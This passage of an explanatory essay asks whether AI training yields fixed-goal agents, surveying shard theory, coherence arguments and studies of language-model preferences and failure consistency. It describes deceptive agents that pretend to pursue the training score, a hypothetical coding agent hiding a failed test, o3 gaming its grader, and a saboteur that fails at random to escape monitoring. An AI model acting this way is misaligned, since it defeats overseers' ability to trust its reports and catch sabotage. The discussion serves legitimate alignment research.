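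The critic also argues that humans didn't need a fixed goal to become so capable. People use the same general planning and reasoning skills for whatever they happen to want. Engineers deliberately built something close to a fixed-goal agent in AlphaZero, which searches through possible moves and compares them all by the chance of winning. But even AlphaZero's network plays well without the search.

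This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence requires a fixed goal. It is a weaker reason to feel reassured, because an agent with shifting aims would still find money, influence and computing power useful for nearly all of them. Such an agent might also build a system with a fixed goal, as humans may soon do.

### Whether varied training selects for one goal

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* ("wrapper-mind" is another name for a fixed-goal agent) tries to supply the missing support for step 3. It grants that simple tasks don't require goals, since a calculator can do arithmetic perfectly without any. But it argues that if training moves an agent through many very different environments, including unfamiliar ones, any set of habits or proxy goal will fail somewhere. Only an agent that aims at the training score itself would do well everywhere. The essay adds that some environments will be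 so harsh that the agent can succeed only by devoting all its resources to the score, so training would gradually remove any other goal as a distraction.

The strength of this pressure depends on how often the proxy fails. Suppose that following a proxy earns a score of 1 in 99 environments out of 100 and 0 in the last, while aiming at the score earns 1 in all of them. The averages are 0.99 and 1. Under the replicator equation, aiming at the score would take about 460 units of time to grow from 1 per cent of the agent's behaviour to half. If the proxy failed in one environment out of ten, this would take only 46. More varied training therefore strengthens the pressure, but a proxy that rarely fails can last a long time.

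A reply to the essay raises the more serious problem that training can't distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour. If an agent wants something merely correlated with the score and is clever enough to know what training rewards, it can aim at the score until training ends. The essay's defence is that more varied training leaves fewer situations in which such an agent would stop pretending. The critic answers that its behaviour in those situations is what matters. He also complains that the claim is hard to test, because a defender can always blame a counterexample on training that wasn't varied enough.

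The agent's existing habits also affect what training can reward. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, an agent can earn points by circling in a lagoon and hitting targets. If it finds this early, the points strengthen the circling, and it seldom gets far enough to learn that finishing the race is also rewarded. The essay's defender replies with the example of a boat that is rewarded for winning and has picked up a habit of turning a circle on the way. Each win strengthens the habit, but boats that turn smaller circles win more often, so it never grows into anything more elaborate. This is a fair point about habits that reduce the agent's reward, but it doesn't apply to a want that has no such effect during training.

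The objection about pretending concerns which goal an agent has. It leaves open how many goals the agent has, since an agent that wanted a correlate of the score could still want nothing else. The essay argues that an agent facing new situations needs machinery for inventing new habits, and that training will build this machinery to serve the score. But several goals can share the same machinery. People use the same reasoning to arrange a wedding and to mend a boiler, and that reasoning doesn't require the two projects to serve a common end.

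### Values as many separate influences

Pope and Turner developed shard theory to explain how this could work. CHAI, an AI safety research centre where Turner worked, summarises the theory in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). The summary describes values as influences on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated in particular contexts. Suppose you tell a joke and your friend smiles. The smile activates your brain's reward circuits, which strengthen the thoughts that led to the joke. After many such moments, you develop an influence, or shard, that favours friendship and is most active when you are with friends or thinking about them.

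*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the same account to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. The reference page *shard theory* adds that the shards in a large network could be sophisticated enough to negotiate with each other. This might explain why people act against their better judgement and why moral reflection sometimes changes what they value.

A simple formula illustrates how such an agent might act in a new situation, but the theory doesn't require any particular equation.

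$$\text{support}(a) = \sum_i c_i(s)\, w_i\, u_i(a)$$

Here w_i is the strength of shard i, c_i(s) is how active that shard is in situation s, from 0 to 1, and u_i(a) is 1 if the shard favours action a and 0 if it doesn't. The agent takes the action with the most support.

A hypothetical coding agent has two shards. Training on conversations gave it an honesty shard with a strength of 2, and training on programming gave it a shard for making work look finished, with a strength of 1.5. For the first time, it has to report on a program that still fails one test.

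| Where the agent writes its report | Support for admitting the failure | Support for hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| In an email to the client | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 |
| In a note inside the code | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 |
| In the same note, after a request to be frank | 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 | 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 |

The agent is honest in the email and dishonest in the note, although it has no hidden plan. Asking which of the two is its real goal would be misleading. The same pattern could explain why ordinary safety training improved the behaviour of Anthropic's cheating model in conversations but not in longer tasks with tools.

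An agent that wanted only approval might behave the same way if it expected the client to check the email but nobody to read the note. Telling the agent that an auditor reads every note would help distinguish the two. The approval-seeker should become honest at once, while the other agent should change only to the extent that the news makes the note seem more like a conversation. The late version of o3 looks more like the approval-seeker in this respect, because it kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed about the grader.

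Shard theory could accommodate o3's behaviour by treating a wish to please graders as one very strong shard. But the theory's main weakness is that almost any behaviour fits some set of shards and strengths. It is more informative when researchers use an agent's training to predict its preferences in advance, as Brown and Young did with their maze agents. The agents kept their old preferences after training on a new goal, as one would expect if reward adds influences without erasing earlier ones.

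### Pressure towards consistency

Even if training produces many competing wants, the competition between them might not last. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will always pay a penny to swap its drink for one it prefers. If it starts with tea, three swaps leave it with tea again and three pennies poorer. Coherence arguments use cases like this to show that an agent wastes resources unless it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a single quantity, its utility.

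Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence depends on what is going on inside an agent as well as on its behaviour. She is answering a standard objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so coherence seems to rule nothing out. Even a creature twitching on the ground could be getting exactly the twitches it wants. To illustrate her answer, Grace describes two parked cars. The couple in one are enjoying each other's company, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second couple will probably drive off once they resolve their conflict.

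Grace's example of an AI with conflicting preferences is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership. It accepts one at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant cares about its owner's money, it has a reason to weigh its preferences more consistently. If it doesn't notice the problem, its developers may fix it, or customers may choose a rival. Grace expects the resulting agent to resemble the original, but with less conflict. An agent that values a red ball at between 10 and 15 blue ones will probably settle on a value such as 12.

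Grace says that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. She adds that computers have sometimes done quickly what took humans that long, so human history may not be a good guide.

A consistent agent can also have many goals. An agent with steady exchange rates between money, friendship and music wastes nothing and still wants all three. Those rates can be different next year without making the agent inconsistent today. Some defenders of fixed goals reply that an agent whose goals change is in conflict with its future self. They imagine Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice would like to chain the werewolf up or cure herself, and the two might agree on a permanent compromise if they could bargain. This makes sense for an agent that sees its future goals as those of an enemy. Most people don't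 feel that way about growing older, although they might about developing an addiction.

One opponent of coherence arguments denies that intelligent systems naturally move towards a fixed goal. He notes that evolution produced animals that value play, friendship and their young for their own sake, without reducing these to one simple aim. Someone with changeable values can avoid obviously wasteful choices and still refuse a pill that would turn them into a utility maximiser, because taking it would sacrifice things they care about. One commenter said that a superintelligent AI would examine its own tangled motives and put them in order, but the opponent replied that this assumes what it needs to prove.

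That seems right for agents that value their own flexibility, but it doesn't cover an agent that values a few things strongly and sees everything else as clutter. Another commenter pointed out that an agent can refuse the pill and still build something that would take it. Anyone can put a capable mind inside a loop that scores its plans against a fixed standard, even if the result is inefficient and a terrible idea.

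### What models say they prefer

If pressure towards coherence affects today's AI, more capable models should have more consistent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 language models. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked the models to choose between two at a time. They put each question several times and in both orders, then looked for the utilities that best explained the answers. In their model, the chance of choosing x over y is

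$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. Φ turns the difference between two outcomes' utilities into a probability. If x averages 1 and y averages 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

More capable models fitted this pattern better. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one with the drinks, compared with a quarter if choices were random. When asked an open-ended question, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option over 60 per cent of the time. They also objected more than smaller models to outcomes in which their own preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't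 mean current models actively resist such changes.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic finding with seven newer models. On average, utilities fitted to some of a model's choices correctly predicted 94 per cent of its other choices. But the paper also found a gap between these stated preferences and what the models did. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) proposes a way to measure how far a model's stated principle differs from the one that guides its choices in detailed scenarios.

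Critics have also questioned how the models interpreted the questions. One critic reran part of the experiment and found that GPT-4o-mini often chose receiving $30 over a stranger being saved from a terminal illness. Its explanation suggested that it had interpreted the options as two pieces of news, not as a choice in which taking the money meant the stranger would die. When the critic made this explicit, it chose to save the stranger more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The original study had also reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the clearer wording greatly reduced such differences between nationalities. One of the study's authors replied that he could not reproduce the choice of $30, and that sums of money had ranked near the bottom in the models he tested. The study found that rankings were largely stable across languages, typing errors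 and several phrasings of the question, so the critic's result casts more doubt on the size of the preferences than on their order.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) used a harder test, built from series of increasingly strong versions of a statement. In one series, for example, a charity might receive £100, then £200, then £300. If a model favours the first version, it should favour each later one more, choosing it more often over a fixed set of 30 other statements. Across 100 series, models were less coherent than the earlier study had suggested, and whether a model reasoned before answering seemed to affect coherence more than its size did.

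Some of the inconsistency is systematic. If a model has one ranking plus random noise, and it chooses option i over j 70 per cent of the time and j over k 80 per cent, it should choose i over k at least 80 per cent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found violations of this rule in gpt-oss-20b's answers to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. The paper attributes the violations to the model having several rankings, which is closer to shard theory than to a single goal.

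Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what a person would pay for things. If someone would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a clock, they should pay £10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. No single utility function could reproduce the models' estimates. This is weaker evidence about a model's own goals, since the models were estimating someone else's preferences.

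Even a perfect fit to a utility function would be little evidence that a model has one fixed goal. Mazeika and colleagues gave each of the 500 outcomes its own utility, so an agent with hundreds of separate wants could fit as well as an agent with one. They also had a Llama model answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The same weights can produce very different rankings, so a consistent set of answers may reflect the character a model is playing rather than the network as a whole.

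### Whether mistakes look like a wrong goal

Another approach is to examine how models fail. An agent pursuing the wrong goal should fail in a consistent way, while an agent without a stable goal should fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by dividing a model's error into bias, which is the error in its average result, and variance, which is how much its results differ between attempts:

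$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

For a programming test that a model passes with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, so the error-incoherence is p. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass on another attempt.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per problem. Failures were more incoherent on problems that took more reasoning or more actions, partly because those problems were harder. But longer attempts at the same problem were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. Compared with smaller Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent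 mistakes on easy questions and tended to make less consistent mistakes on the hardest questions, though the latter trend was noisy.

In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, but bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. They seem to have learned where to go sooner than they learned to keep heading there. This is slight evidence that a network can learn a goal without pursuing it steadily.

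Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. The models they tested all date from 2025, and most of the tasks had an agreed right answer that training had probably rewarded. The researchers say that if the reward is wrong, consistent error could become the main kind of failure as models improve. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are a warning here, since hundreds of them worked towards the same end.

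The measure can also miss a hidden goal. An agent that wants to sabotage a company's software might do so in one task out of 20, chosen at random to avoid suspicion. It would pass its tests 95 per cent of the time, so its failures would score 95 per cent for incoherence and look like noise. Running each task again would usually produce working software, but it wouldn't reveal that the failures had a common purpose. Somebody would have to read what the agent did in the failed attempts and check whether they served the same aim.
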